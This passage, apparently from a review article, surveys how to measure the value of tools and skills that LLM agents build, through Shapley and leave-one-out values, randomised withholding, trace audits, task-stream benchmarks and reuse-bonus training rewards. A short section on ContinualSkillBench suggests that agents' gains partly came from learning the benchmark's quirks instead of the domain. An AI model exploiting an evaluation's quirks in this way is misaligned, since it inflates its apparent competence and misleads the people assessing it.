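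φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of tools that does not include i, and |S| is the number of tools in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the tools in S come before i.

In half of all orders, B is added before its copy and contributes four successes. In the other half, B is added after the copy and contributes none. Its Shapley value is therefore ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, and the copy has the same value.

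| | Leave-one-out value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Tool A: date wrapper | 0 | 0 |
| Tool B: invoice parser | 0 | 2 |
| Copy of tool B | 0 | 2 |
| Tool C: single-task code | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 4 |

Shapley values always add up to v(N) − v(no tools), the gain from the whole library. They also split the credit evenly between B and the text-conversion function in the example where each depends on the other.

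But a Shapley value doesn't predict the effect of deleting a tool. Each copy of B has a Shapley value of two, yet deleting one copy loses no successes, and deleting the other as well loses four. If each copy's description adds 5,000 tokens over the 100 tasks and a solved task is worth P tokens, a copy's Shapley value minus those tokens is 2P − 5,000. This is positive whenever P exceeds 2,500, which would suggest keeping both copies although one is redundant. Leave-one-out values are better than Shapley values for deciding what to delete next, though Shapley values are better for dividing credit.

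Exact Shapley values also take many runs to compute. A library of 20 tools has over a million possible subsets, and the agent would have to attempt the test tasks with each one. Researchers therefore usually estimate the values from a sample of the orders in which the tools could be added.

### Evidence from the parts of a skill

Two recent studies compare these methods on the parts of a single skill, such as its rules, examples and scripts. Measuring the value of each tool in a library is mathematically the same problem, although tools may depend on one another less than sentences in a document do.

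In *What Is a Skill Worth?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) divided four automatically written skills into 16 to 49 parts each. Using GPT-5.5 as the agent, they measured how much each skill's content raised the score, then checked whether the values of the parts added up to that gain.

| Benchmark | Gain from the content, in points | Sum of Shapley values | Sum of leave-one-out values |
|---|---|---|---|
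| LiveMath | 15.0 | 14.6 | −12.5 |
| OfficeQA | 19.8 | 18.8 | 87.5 |
| Spreadsheet | 50.0 | 47.9 | −50.0 |
| ALFWorld | 5.0 | 5.2 | −50.0 |

The contrast is less impressive than it looks. Along any one order, the changes must add up to the difference between the full skill and the empty one, so the Shapley estimates had to come close to that difference. The leave-one-out totals are sums of many noisy differences, and their error ranges are very wide (−150 to +50 points for Spreadsheet).

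The study's other tests are more informative. Li and colleagues planted parts with known roles in artificial skills, and their method recovered them all. Leave-one-out gave a redundant pair no credit and counted a complementary pair's value twice, as in the invented example. Li and colleagues also found a redundant pair in the real spreadsheet skill, where removing either part hardly changed the score but removing both clearly lowered it. When they deleted parts from lowest to highest estimated value, performance held up better using Shapley values than using leave-one-out values or a language model's ratings, and better than when they deleted parts in random order.

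The study also has a useful way of separating a part's content from its length. The researchers either delete the part or replace it with neutral text of the same length:

value of the content = Shapley value when neutral text replaces the part

cost of the space = value of the content − Shapley value when the part is simply deleted

A part that has valuable content but uses many tokens is worth shortening rather than deleting. An editing model used these figures to revise the four skills. The new versions kept 69% of the original tokens on average and scored 1.3 points lower. The change was not statistically significant on any benchmark, but the error ranges include losses of 5 to 14 points.

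If one tool calls another, removing the second also breaks the first, so part of any drop in performance comes from the broken tool. Li and colleagues test only combinations that include everything their parts refer to. For a library, this would mean never offering a tool without the functions it calls.

Li and colleagues calculate that even an estimate would take 40,800 runs for a skill with 50 parts, tested on 40 tasks in ten orders with both kinds of removal. They test each order on only eight tasks and stop once the score is close to that of the full skill, which by their formula would cut the total to about 1,900 runs.

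Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillShapley*, avoided estimation by choosing three skills with 9 to 11 steps and testing every possible version, between 512 and 2,048 per skill. Leave-one-out gave many steps identical values, while the Shapley values differed, partly because they scored each version on just three tasks, so a single difference could take only a few values. Removing the steps with the highest Shapley values lowered success fastest, but this test favours Shapley values because they average over many partial versions of the skill.

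The rankings make sense when you read the steps. The valuable ones connected a condition to an action, such as one that explained when a factory schedule should move a job to another machine. Steps that only gave background information, such as why Word splits up certain text, had little value or slightly negative value.

### Randomised withholding

A cheaper method is to hide each tool in a random share of tasks and compare the results:

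estimated value = success rate when the tool is available − success rate when it is hidden

Since the system decides separately for each tool, every run provides evidence about all of them at once.

*Not All Skills Help* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied this to GPT-5.1's library of 103 written skills for AppWorld. The researchers drew 12 random selections, keeping each skill with a probability of 0.4, and tested each selection on 15 tasks. This took 180 runs, whereas leave-one-out testing would have taken 104 × 15 = 1,560, even with a single run per task.

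They also calculated each skill's effect on each task. One skill instructs the agent to check that names in a note match contacts unambiguously before it requests payments. Its average effect was −0.03, but its estimated effect was +0.50 on tasks about shared expenses, where the check catches real confusions, and −0.67 on tasks involving a single app, where it makes the agent look up irrelevant contacts. From the average alone, the skill looks harmless, and a curator would not know that it needed a condition limiting when it applies.

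The explanation is plausible, but the figures for this skill are weak evidence. Each estimate compares about five runs with seven, so its standard error can be as large as 0.29. With errors that large, the highest of 15 estimates would average about +0.50 and the lowest about −0.50, even if the skill had no effect on any task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method would detect a true effect of 0.30 on one task only 38.5% of the time. They estimate that using 50 selections instead of 12 would raise this to 98%.

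Their results across many tasks are better evidence. For each new task, they hid the skills that seemed to have done harm on similar tasks. This raised GPT-5.1's success rate on 168 test tasks from 69.9% to 77.4%. When they hid the skills with the best scores instead, performance fell by 4.7 points. A shorter prompt alone would not explain that difference, so the estimates must contain some information about which skills help.

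Whether randomised withholding gives the right answer for a library depends on several assumptions.

The method measures a tool's average effect in a partial library, and that effect changes with the share of tools available. Suppose B and its copy are each available with probability p. B adds nothing when the copy is present and four successes per 100 tasks when it is absent, so its expected value is 4 × (1 − p). This is 2 when p is 0.5, the same as the Shapley value here, but only 0.4 when p is 0.9. As p approaches 1, the estimate approaches the leave-one-out value of 0.

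Hiding a tool in one task must not affect later tasks. If the agent rewrites the missing tool and saves it, later tasks will have a replacement, and the original will seem less valuable than it is. The library and the agent's memory therefore have to stay fixed during the test.

If the retriever never shows the agent a tool, hiding that tool changes nothing, so its estimated value is zero however good it is. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, found this problem in systems that store memories of past conversations. They could not estimate the value of 54% of the needed memories on one benchmark and 67% on another, because the retriever never selected them. To fix this, they reserved a few places in the prompt for randomly chosen memories. The chance that a needed memory scored higher than an unneeded one rose from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.66.

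The same applies to tools. An estimate of zero correctly shows that a tool does nothing under the current retriever, but it doesn't justify deleting a tool that a better retriever might find. Behnam and Wang also recommend giving every item nearly equal exposure. In one of their examples, each of 32 memories should appear between five and six times on average, but if each appearance were drawn independently, about a third would appear fewer than five times.

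The comparison needs enough tasks to detect a tool's effect. Withholding B in half of 100 tasks leaves 50 in each group. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5/50), or 10 points, while the true effect is 4 points. Getting the standard error down to 2 points, half the effect, would take about 2,500 tasks, although the same tasks could be used to test every tool in the library. Comparing only invoice tasks requires far fewer. B's effect on those is 50 points, so 16 of them would be enough, and a set of about 200 tasks would contain that many. Researchers must define this group by the type of task, not by whether the agent called B, because the agent cannot call B when it is withheld.

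### What paired traces add

All these methods compare final results, so they don't show how a tool changed the agent's work. In *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the full records, or traces, of runs with and without a skill. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 49 tasks from SWE-Skills-Bench, once in each condition.

Their program sorts each run's actions into reading, writing, searching, executing and reasoning, and divides each run into phases such as implementation and testing. It then matches corresponding parts of the two runs and records where they differ. It checks those differences for five patterns, including copying unsuitable text from the skill, creating files that the task didn't ask for, and handling an unusual case that the other run missed.

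The average pass rate rose by only 0.3 points and did not change on 45 of the 49 tasks. Yet the program found 696 differences and 522 instances of the five patterns. Most were in the 37 tasks on which the agent already passed at least 90% of the checks without a skill, so the pass rate could hardly rise. On 12 of these tasks, the run with the skill used at least 1.5 times as many tokens without passing any more checks.

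Those totals overstate what the skills did, because two runs of the same agent on the same task differ even when neither has a skill. The researchers ran each condition only once, so they could not subtract that variation. They also did not check the program's labels against human judgement. Individual traces are more convincing when the changed behaviour matches the skill's text.

The share of passed checks fell on only one task, from 100% to 80% with the skill. The skill ended with an instruction to commit and document the work, and the agent stopped there. Without the skill, it had gone on to test its code. None of the program's five patterns covered this problem, which the researchers found by reading the traces. Someone who saw only the score would probably delete the skill, when adding a testing step before the last instruction might fix it.

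A trace can also show where a gain came from and how many tokens it took. A skill for setting up automated builds raised the share of passed checks from 64% to 79%, but the agent used 22 times as many tokens. Much of the difference came early in the run, when the agent read large parts of the skill and considered file layouts that it never explored without the skill. A shorter skill with only the useful layouts might keep most of the gain and use far fewer tokens, which another pair of runs could test.

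## Task streams in which the library persists

An ablation measures what a finished library contributes, but not how well the agent chose which problems were worth building a tool for, repaired tools that failed and deleted those it no longer needed. Suppose two agents have the same good library after 100 tasks, but one had it after 20 tasks and the other collected useless functions for 95 tasks before fixing its library. Testing the frozen libraries would give both agents the same score, although the first had good tools for 80 tasks and the second for only five.

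A task stream shows this difference because every task is scored while the library is still changing. The agent solves the tasks in order, without knowing what comes next, and keeps its library from one task to the next.

### One run, step by step

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualSkillBench*, built five streams of 100 tasks each, covering law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work. The finance stream starts with a question about how much cash a company held in 2018 and 2019. Task 35 requires a growth rate, and task 81 requires a program that calculates a company's cost of capital. Each task has four steps:

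1. The agent receives the task and a list of the skills in its library. It can also read notes on earlier tasks and the feedback it got on them.
2. It solves the task, with or without stored skills.
3. An automatic judge grades the result, and the agent reads the score and the reasons for it.
4. The agent can write a new skill or revise an old one before the next task.

One skill that GPT-5.3-Codex wrote for financial tables includes a warning against reporting cash alone when the question refers to cash plus short-term investments, along with instructions to check units and the order of the years. The agent gets instructions for creating and revising skills but none for deleting them, so the benchmark provides little evidence about decisions to delete skills.

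The researchers also run every task independently, resetting the agent's history and library each time. This gives a baseline for each position in the stream.

### Scores for a stream

Let sₜ be the agent's score on task t in the stream, and uₜ its score on the same task after a reset. Then

sequential gap = average of (sₜ − uₜ) over all tasks

A positive gap means the agent did better with its past experience than without it. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) calls this gap "gain".

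*Success by position* applies the same subtraction to successive parts of the stream, such as tasks 1–20 and 21–40. The subtraction is necessary because many streams get harder, so an agent's raw success rate may fall even as its library improves. If stored tools cause the gain, the difference should start near zero and grow as the library fills. A large difference by the second or third task suggests the agent has learned something simpler, such as the expected answer format.

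*Cumulative cost* adds up everything the agent has spent so far:

cost after T tasks = sum over tasks 1 to T of (solving + making and revising tools + reading the library and history)

Suppose an agent without a library uses 10,000 tokens per task. An agent that builds a library uses 14,000 per task for the first 20 tasks, while it makes tools, and 9,000 per task after that. It is 80,000 tokens behind after task 20 and catches up at task 100. Someone who measured only the last 20 of those 100 tasks would report a 10% saving, even though both agents used the same number of tokens overall.

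An agent can score well on these measures and still get worse at older kinds of task. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) check for this in streams of five simulated trading episodes. After each episode, they freeze a copy of the agent's memories or skills and test it on held-out episodes. In some streams, the agent learns about one kind of market and then sees three others, which tests whether it retains the first lesson. In other streams, the rule it has learned stops being true. None of the nine methods did well on every test. SkillOpt improved on new episodes similar to those it had seen, but lost more of what it had learned than an agent that stored nothing. A method that stored single pieces of evidence adapted best after two examples of a changed rule, but did worse than the agent without memory on similar new episodes.

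Counting how often an agent revises a skill is no substitute for testing the skill. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) describes an agent that learned to use the image editor GIMP and repeatedly revised a skill for adding transparency. The agent succeeded in only 2 of 35 rounds on the task that the skill came from.

### Saved skills against remembered feedback

Guan and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.7 on all five streams. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average sequential gap was +0.078 on tasks where both conditions produced a valid output, and +0.071 on all tasks. By the first measure, scores improved in 14 of the 15 model-stream combinations. GPT-5.3-Codex gained the most (+0.098) and Opus 4.7 the least (+0.058), although Opus had the best average score without a past.

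This gap doesn't isolate the library, because the agent in the stream also had its earlier work and feedback. The researchers therefore added a third condition, in which the agent kept the same context and feedback but could not create or revise skills. They ran it with GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.7 on law, finance and healthcare:

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reset before every task | 0.469 |
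| Context and feedback, no saved skills | 0.585 |
| Context, feedback and saved skills | 0.582 |

The whole average gain came from remembering earlier tasks, and saving skills added nothing. But the effect of skills differed by type of task. With skills, the agent did better on questions with one exact answer in five of six comparisons and tied in the sixth. On open-ended answers, which a language model graded against a list of criteria, it did worse in five of six. Guan and colleagues suggest that skills help the agent follow fixed procedures and strict output rules, but can make it follow earlier solutions too closely on open-ended tasks.

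Some of the gain from feedback may come from learning how the benchmark works. GPT-5.3-Codex's score on exact-answer healthcare questions rose from 0.321 to 0.857, with or without saved skills. The model probably didn't learn that much medicine from a few dozen graded tasks. One of Opus 4.7's healthcare skills begins with advice largely specific to this benchmark, which is to write the output file first, at a given path, because some turns get cut off.

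The results by domain point the same way. Guan and colleagues had a model label the core skills that each task requires, and calculated how many of them had already come up earlier in the stream:

| Stream | Core skills already seen, average per task | Average sequential gap, three models |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 23.2% | +0.149 |
| Law | 29.8% | +0.058 |
| Finance | 36.6% | +0.076 |
| Mathematics | 41.6% | +0.052 |
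| Office | 46.2% | +0.054 |

Skills recurred least in the healthcare stream, yet it had by far the largest gain. If reuse of procedures drove the gains, the streams where skills recurred most should have gained the most. Five streams are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern fits the result that saved skills added nothing on average.

GPT-4o, the weaker model, wrote 384 skills over the five streams, while GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 205, but GPT-4o called its skills less often. Guan and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o storing fragments tied to single tasks, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex merged related experience into general procedures.

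### SkillCraft and repetition within a task

*SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) builds repetition into its tasks. In a typical task, the agent makes a series of tool calls to fetch the same information about each of several cat breeds, countries or code repositories. There are 21 families of tasks, each with six versions. The easiest versions have three items with three calls each, and the hardest have five items with five calls each. The agent can save a series of calls as a function, which the system checks for errors, and then run it on the next item.

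All eight models used fewer tokens when they could save functions. GPT-5.2's average fell from 1.23 million per task to 0.26 million, and its success rate rose from 87% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 1.36 million tokens to 0.40 million and from 94% success to 96%. MiniMax-M2.1, which already used few tokens, reduced its use by only 11%. Chen and colleagues give two reasons for the reductions. Inside a function, one call passes its result directly to the next, so the model doesn't have to read and repeat it. The model also plans the series of calls once instead of once per item.

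However, each task has its own library in these experiments. The models called each saved function three to five times on average, but on different items of the same task, which does not count as reuse in a later task. An agent could get the same savings from a loop that it deletes afterwards.

Chen and colleagues tested something close to this on 48 tasks by having the agent write single-use scripts with all the values fixed in the code:

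| Model | No saved code | Saved functions | Single-use scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% solved, 1.72M tokens | 90%, 0.34M | 96%, 0.16M |
| GPT-5.2 | 94% solved, 1.18M tokens | 90%, 0.26M | 85%, 0.06M |

Single-use scripts saved even more tokens than functions. So most of the saving came from writing code instead of making calls one at a time, and the agent didn't need to keep the code to save tokens. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra work of designing a function that accepts different inputs. That work can only be worthwhile if the agent reuses the function.

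Another experiment tested transfer between tasks by copying functions from one difficulty level into tasks of another and then freezing the library. With functions from easy tasks, Claude used 19% fewer tokens on hard tasks of the same families, and Gemini 3 Pro used 41% fewer. With functions from the hard tasks themselves, Claude used 76% fewer. This is evidence that the functions transfer, but also that measuring token savings on reruns of the same task greatly overstates the savings on a different one.

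The benchmark also tested letting functions call other saved functions, which lowered GPT-5.2's success rate from 90% to 79%. In one case, a function for dog breeds returned an empty field for a rare breed, which crashed the function that called it and then the function that called that one. In a growing library, an early mistake can spread in the same way to every tool that depends on the faulty one.

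### EvoClawBench and the cost of writing skills

Peng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoClawBench*, put the cost of making skills into the comparison. Their 100 tasks contain 502 sub-problems, usually at least five similar ones per task, such as converting several data files or reviewing several programs for security flaws. Each agent works in three ways:

- It solves the task without skills.
- It writes skills after reading the task, and a fresh run then solves the task with them.
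- It solves the task once, writes skills from a summary of that run and its grades, and then solves the same task again in a fresh run.

Peng and colleagues tested five models in two harnesses, OpenClaw and nanobot. The average scores are in percent, with the number of skills the agent wrote in parentheses. The averages include one simple test task beyond the official 100.

| Harness and model | No skill | Skill written before | Skill written after a first run |
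|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 18.6 | 18.1 (22) | 1.1 (0) |
| OpenClaw, Qwen3.6-Plus | 19.2 | 17.4 (21) | 19.1 (22) |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.0 | 15.1 (21) | 0.0 (0) |
| OpenClaw, MiniMax-M2.7 | 18.9 | 17.0 (26) | 19.1 (20) |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 mini | 19.1 | 19.4 (22) | 19.4 (20) |
| nanobot, GPT-5.4 | 96.1 | 96.7 (101) | 96.2 (100) |
| nanobot, Qwen3.6-Plus | 56.5 | 59.9 (70) | 54.3 (39) |
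| nanobot, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 77.8 | 4.8 (27) | 1.0 (0) |
| nanobot, MiniMax-M2.7 | 91.0 | 92.9 (99) | 94.5 (99) |
| nanobot, GPT-5.4 mini | 88.7 | 87.4 (100) | 89.8 (82) |

Apart from the collapses, the changes are small and go in both directions. The largest gain is 3.5 points, for MiniMax-M2.7 with skills written after a first run. Peng and colleagues attribute most of the losses to skills that fit a second run badly, for example because they preserve an assumption that held only in the first. That can't explain the three cases where the score fell to about 1% or less, because the agent wrote no skills in any of them. Something else in the procedure must have failed.

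In a small follow-up on four tasks, normal skills written in advance raised the score by 4 points, an irrelevant skill by 1.5 and an empty skill by almost 20. Peng and colleagues conclude that new instructions, a fresh context and chance can produce gains that look like the effect of a skill.

For the models and workflows with reported ratios, the full procedure used 2.5 to 4.8 times as many tokens as solving the task directly. On a subset of 12 tasks with GPT-5.4 mini, model charges rose from $1.26 to $3.75 with skills written before the task and $4.13 with skills written after it, while scores fell slightly. Runs with a finished skill were no cheaper than runs without one, so reuse would never recover the extra money. They were faster, so reuse would recover the extra time after 14 uses for skills written before the task and 9 for skills written after it.

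EvoClawBench has the agent rerun the same task with the same files, so it is not a stream in the full sense. It measures whether the agent can write down a procedure that works again, and what that costs.

### Ordinary tasks in one long session

These benchmarks all use tasks that contain repetition by design. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) instead runs existing tasks one after another in a single session. A session consists of either up to 20 requests to a personal assistant on a simulated phone, or up to 40 programming issues from the same code repository in their historical order.

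Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored, on average, within 1.7 points of their scores after a reset, while DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 5.9 points lower. All three generated 20% to 60% fewer tokens per task, but they also read a longer history, so the total cost may not have fallen. On the phone tasks, the reduction began with the second task, before the agents could have built up much of a library.

The agents also began, unprompted, to write Python scripts and save them in their home directory for later tasks. One script fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, so it would miss contacts on any longer list. The agents reused the script, including its limit, in later tasks. In 1,574 runs, scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for scripts that checked whether they had retrieved everything. Froger and colleagues did not assign scripts to tasks at random, so other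 differences may explain part of the gap.

These agents kept everything, including the conversation, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of their scripts. But it shows that the large gains in streams designed for learning may not appear on ordinary tasks, even when those tasks share a phone or a code repository.

### Recurrence and stream length

How soon a tool pays for itself depends on how often its kind of task comes up. In the invented example, the invoice parser (B) took 20,000 tokens to make, saves 3,000 per call and adds 50 to every task. If invoices appear in a share r of later tasks, then

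tasks needed to recover the cost = 20,000 ÷ (3,000r − 50)

If 16% of the tasks involve invoices, the parser makes up for the tokens spent building it after 47 tasks. At 8% this takes 106 tasks, and at 4% it takes 286. Below about 1.7% it never happens, because the parser's description uses more tokens than its calls save. In a stream of 50 tasks, the same parser would therefore look worthwhile or wasteful depending on how many invoices the researchers included.

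A tool can be useful more often in a longer stream, but only if the agent keeps using it. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) followed coding agents through chains of related tasks. The agents' reuse of their own earlier functions fell by 8 to 24 percentage points between the second task and the last, even though the instructions kept listing those functions. They also rewrote existing code more often as the chain went on.

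Keeping more of its raw history can also hurt an agent. Froger and colleagues allowed this on the programming issues by enlarging the context window from 200,000 to 1 million tokens, and all three models did worse. DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 15.1 points lower than it did after a reset.

### Task order

Guan and colleagues put easier tasks first and, within each difficulty level, favoured tasks likely to teach something needed later. This gives the agent a good chance to build basic skills before it needs them, but users won't arrange their requests this way.

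Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, showed how much task order can matter. They tested two systems that store written lessons or workflows, using GPT-5-mini on the 812 web-browsing tasks of WebArena. The benchmark's usual order runs roughly from easy to hard. In that order, one of the systems, ReasoningBank, scored 1.5 points higher than the same agent without memory, which could be chance. When they shuffled the tasks, it scored 4.5 points lower on average.

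Part of the problem was that the system stored bad advice, recommending programming interfaces to an agent that could only use a browser. Giving the system grading criteria, feedback from the environment and a clearer description of what the agent could do removed 31% of the loss, but the rest remains unexplained.

However, starting with easy tasks is not always best. *Experience Makes Skillful* (2026) compared four task orders for building a library of medical skills, and random order gave the best overall result. The paper's explanation is that a mixture of tasks prevents one narrow type from dominating the early library.

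The spacing of tasks matters too. If an agent deletes any tool it hasn't used for 20 tasks, it will keep an invoice parser when eight invoices arrive in a row but lose it when they arrive 25 tasks apart. Whether the deletion rule looks sensible can therefore depend on the order of the tasks, even when the tasks themselves are the same.

A single run through one task order is weak evidence, because early luck determines what the agent stores, which affects every later task. Statistically, 100 tasks in one stream are closer to one observation than to 100. Ye and colleagues ran each experiment three times, and on WebArena's 180 GitLab tasks the gap between the best and worst run was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. *EASE* (2026) uses a better design, running the same 120 tasks in six orders and starting each time with an empty library.

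### Feedback and what the baseline may remember

Feedback determines which lessons an agent can learn. In ContinualSkillBench, the agent sees a score and the reasons for it after every task. Ye and colleagues gave their systems the true result, because the automatic judges used in earlier studies were often wrong. A real user may give no feedback, or may accept a wrong answer without noticing. An agent could then store a faulty procedure as a success, so results obtained with reliable grades probably overstate how well it would maintain a library on its own.

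The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. In Guan and colleagues' third experiment, an agent that kept skills, context and feedback scored 0.113 higher than one that kept nothing, but 0.003 lower than one that kept only context and feedback. A company could use the first comparison to decide whether to let its agent remember anything, and the second to decide whether to add a skill library to that memory.

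Asawa and colleagues also found that plain memory is hard to beat. Their six domains contain hidden regularities, such as a database's odd naming rules, that an agent can discover only by working there. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context got 25.4% of the possible gain, the highest of any system tested. ACE, which maintains a written playbook, got 8.6% and cost the most, at $62.80 per full run.

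Neither study shows that a library is useless. Guan and colleagues let their agent keep its context in both conditions, so they tested whether skills add to memory, not whether skills could replace it. After thousands of tasks, an agent can't fit its full history in context, and a compact library might preserve what matters. A test of this would need to give two agents the same limited space, one for skills and the other for notes on past tasks.

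### How often real work repeats

A stream built to contain reuse can show that an agent is able to exploit repetition, but not how much repetition there is in real work, because the researchers set the amount when they chose the tasks. Guan and colleagues, for example, selected their 500 tasks from about 30,000, partly for their relevance to a few core skills. As a result, 69.5% of the tasks after the first in each stream need at least one core skill that an earlier task also needed, and this figure can't be used to estimate how often skills recur in the work of lawyers or accountants.

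Some data from real use exist, but they measure repetition in people's work rather than reuse of agent-made tools. *Activity Frames* (2026) analysed recordings of desktop work and found that 83.1% of actions belonged to a repeated sequence, mostly typing and moving between fields. Only 9.0% of actions were part of an identifiable routine that someone could delegate, and the share was 7.7% in later data from the same users.

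*Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026) examined an agent service in production, where automatic triggers started 35.8% of tasks. Among the recurring automated tasks, 88.3% belonged to groups that typically repeat at least every 30 minutes, though this figure doesn't show what share of all work recurs. Such frequent jobs look like good candidates for stored tools, but an ordinary script may be enough if a job is identical each time.

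Even on the same set of tasks, the amount of repetition depends on how researchers sample them. *PastForward* (2026) measured how many of a phone agent's steps repeated an earlier transition from one screen to another. The share was 11.2% when the agent did each of 116 tasks once, and 15.1% when the researchers repeated tasks to match the mix of apps that real users open.

Records of real sessions are also hard to turn into streams. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) started with 8,866 public sessions between developers and coding agents. It excluded sessions with missing files, private dependencies or no substantial code changes, and it excluded developers with fewer than three usable tasks. This left 206 sessions from 13 developers.

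The most important number here is the share of an agent's real tasks that contain a sub-task that a tool from an earlier task could solve. None of these sources gives it, and there appears to be no published estimate. Until there is one, a company would have to measure this share in its own logs to tell whether a gain on one of these benchmarks is likely to carry over to its own work.

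## Training rewards that pay for using a tool

Tool scores can serve as training rewards, so that the agent learns to make and use tools that score well. The reuse count is the easiest score to use this way because it requires no extra runs. A *reuse bonus* is extra reward for using a stored tool, usually given only if the task also succeeds.

Such a bonus rewards the use of a tool on later tasks, which ordinary rewards omit, but like the reuse count, it does not measure how much each call helped.

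### How SAGE pays for reuse

Wang and colleagues used a method called SAGE to train their AppWorld agent, the one that writes its own Spotify login function. SAGE extends GRPO from single tasks to pairs of tasks from the same scenario. In each attempt, the agent solves the first task with an empty library and the second with the functions it saved from the first. SAGE computes a separate reward for each task.

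Let r₁ and r₂ be the ordinary rewards for the two tasks, which range from 0 to 1 depending on how many checks the agent passes. Let s₁ and s₂ be 1 if the agent fully solves the task and 0 otherwise. Let u be 1 if the agent uses a function from the first task in the second, and 0 if it doesn't. The rewards are

R₁ = r₁ + s₁ × s₂ × u

R₂ = r₂ + s₂ × u

The agent gets a bonus of 1 on the first task if it solves both tasks and reuses a function. It gets a bonus of 1 on the second task if it solves that task with such a function, even if it failed the first. Each bonus equals the full reward for solving a task. The number of calls doesn't affect the bonus, because u is the same for one call as for twenty.

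The bonus in R₁ rewards the agent for making functions. The program uses only R₁ to adjust the agent's behaviour on the first task, so without the bonus, the agent would get no reward on that task for a function that made the second task easy.

In the earlier example of eight successful attempts, four of which wrote a reusable function, every advantage was zero. Suppose a second task follows, which the agent always solves, reusing the function if it has one. R₁ is 2 in four attempts and 1 in the other four. The average is 1.5, and SAGE does not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1/2 for the attempts with reuse and −1/2 for those without. Training now encourages reusable functions, but it also discourages correct direct solutions.

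### Three rewards compared

Wang and colleagues first trained the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to imitate 1,129 examples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet V2, then trained it with SAGE on pairs of tasks from 24 scenarios. To test the reuse bonus, they also trained versions with two other rewards. One used only r₁ and r₂. The other added 1 to both rewards whenever the agent solved both tasks, whether or not it reused a function.

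| Reward | Tasks solved | Scenarios solved | Steps per task | Tokens generated per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse bonus | 72.0% | 60.7% | 12.1 | 1,475 |
| Ordinary reward only | 69.8% | 55.4% | 13.1 | 1,469 |
| Bonus for joint success | 67.9% | 56.6% | 15.7 | 1,361 |

A scenario counts as solved only if the agent solves all three of its tasks. The test set has 168 tasks in 56 scenarios, so the reuse bonus's lead over the ordinary reward is about four tasks and three scenarios. Each figure averages three evaluations of the same trained model, so the comparison doesn't show how much the results would change if the researchers repeated the training. A lead this small could partly be luck.

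The agent trained with the reuse bonus used stored functions in a larger share of tasks than the other two agents. It also saved more functions and used more of those it saved. But when an agent used a function, its success rate was about the same under all three rewards. The bonus seems to have taught the agent to use functions more often but not more successfully. This evidence is indirect, because an agent that uses functions more often may also use them on harder tasks.

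The agent trained with the bonus for joint success used functions even less than the one trained with the ordinary reward. This happened even though the bonus looks closer to a measure of value, since it rewards the agent's work on the first task when it succeeds on the second. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent rarely reused functions early in training, so most of the task pairs it solved involved no reuse. The bonus would then have reinforced working without functions.

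A reuse bonus also has little to reward unless the agent can already succeed with its functions. When the researchers applied SAGE to the original model without the imitation stage, the model solved only 40.7% of tasks and 25.6% of scenarios.

### What the library explains

The comparison with an empty library, mentioned earlier for the trained agent, also covers whole scenarios and the agent before SAGE training:

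| Stage | Library | Tasks solved | Scenarios solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | In use | 55.2% | 41.7% | 11.4 |
| After imitation | Empty | 54.8% | 39.9% | 13.5 |
| After SAGE | In use | 72.0% | 60.7% | 12.1 |
| After SAGE | Empty | 71.4% | 54.8% | 16.0 |

SAGE raised the share of tasks solved by 16.8 points with the library and by 16.6 points without it, so almost all of the improvement came from the agent getting better at operating the apps, not from its stored functions.

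The library accounts for more of the other results. It added 1.8 points to scenario completion before SAGE and 5.9 points after, and the steps it saved per task rose from 2.1 to 3.9.

The library mainly made the agent more consistent across similar tasks, so it completed more scenarios without solving noticeably more tasks. With the library, the agent solved about 121 of the 168 tasks, and 102 of these were in fully solved scenarios. With an empty library, it solved about 120, but only 92 were in fully solved scenarios. Greater consistency is plausible because a function that works on one task will probably work on its variants, while a faulty one may fail on all of them.

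Imitation of Claude's short solutions, not the library, is the better explanation for SAGE's largest reported saving. The SAGE-trained agent generated 59% fewer tokens than an agent trained with plain GRPO and no library, which used 3,613 per task. But when the researchers started plain GRPO from the same imitation-trained model that SAGE started from, the resulting agent used only 1,284 tokens per task, fewer than SAGE.

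This second GRPO agent is also a fairer baseline for comparing success rates. It solved 66.1% of tasks and 51.2% of scenarios, so SAGE was ahead by 5.9 and 9.5 points. SAGE with the ordinary reward was ahead by 3.7 and 4.2 points, so the reuse bonus accounts for the other 2.2 and 5.3 points.

### Looking further ahead

In a pair of tasks, a function can prove useful only on the second task, which the researchers choose to resemble the first. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained the agent on all three tasks of a scenario. For each task it solves, the agent gets one bonus if the task's functions contribute to success on at least one later task, and another if it used a function from an earlier task. The first bonus is the same whether a function helps with one later task or both, so it doesn't favour more widely useful functions.

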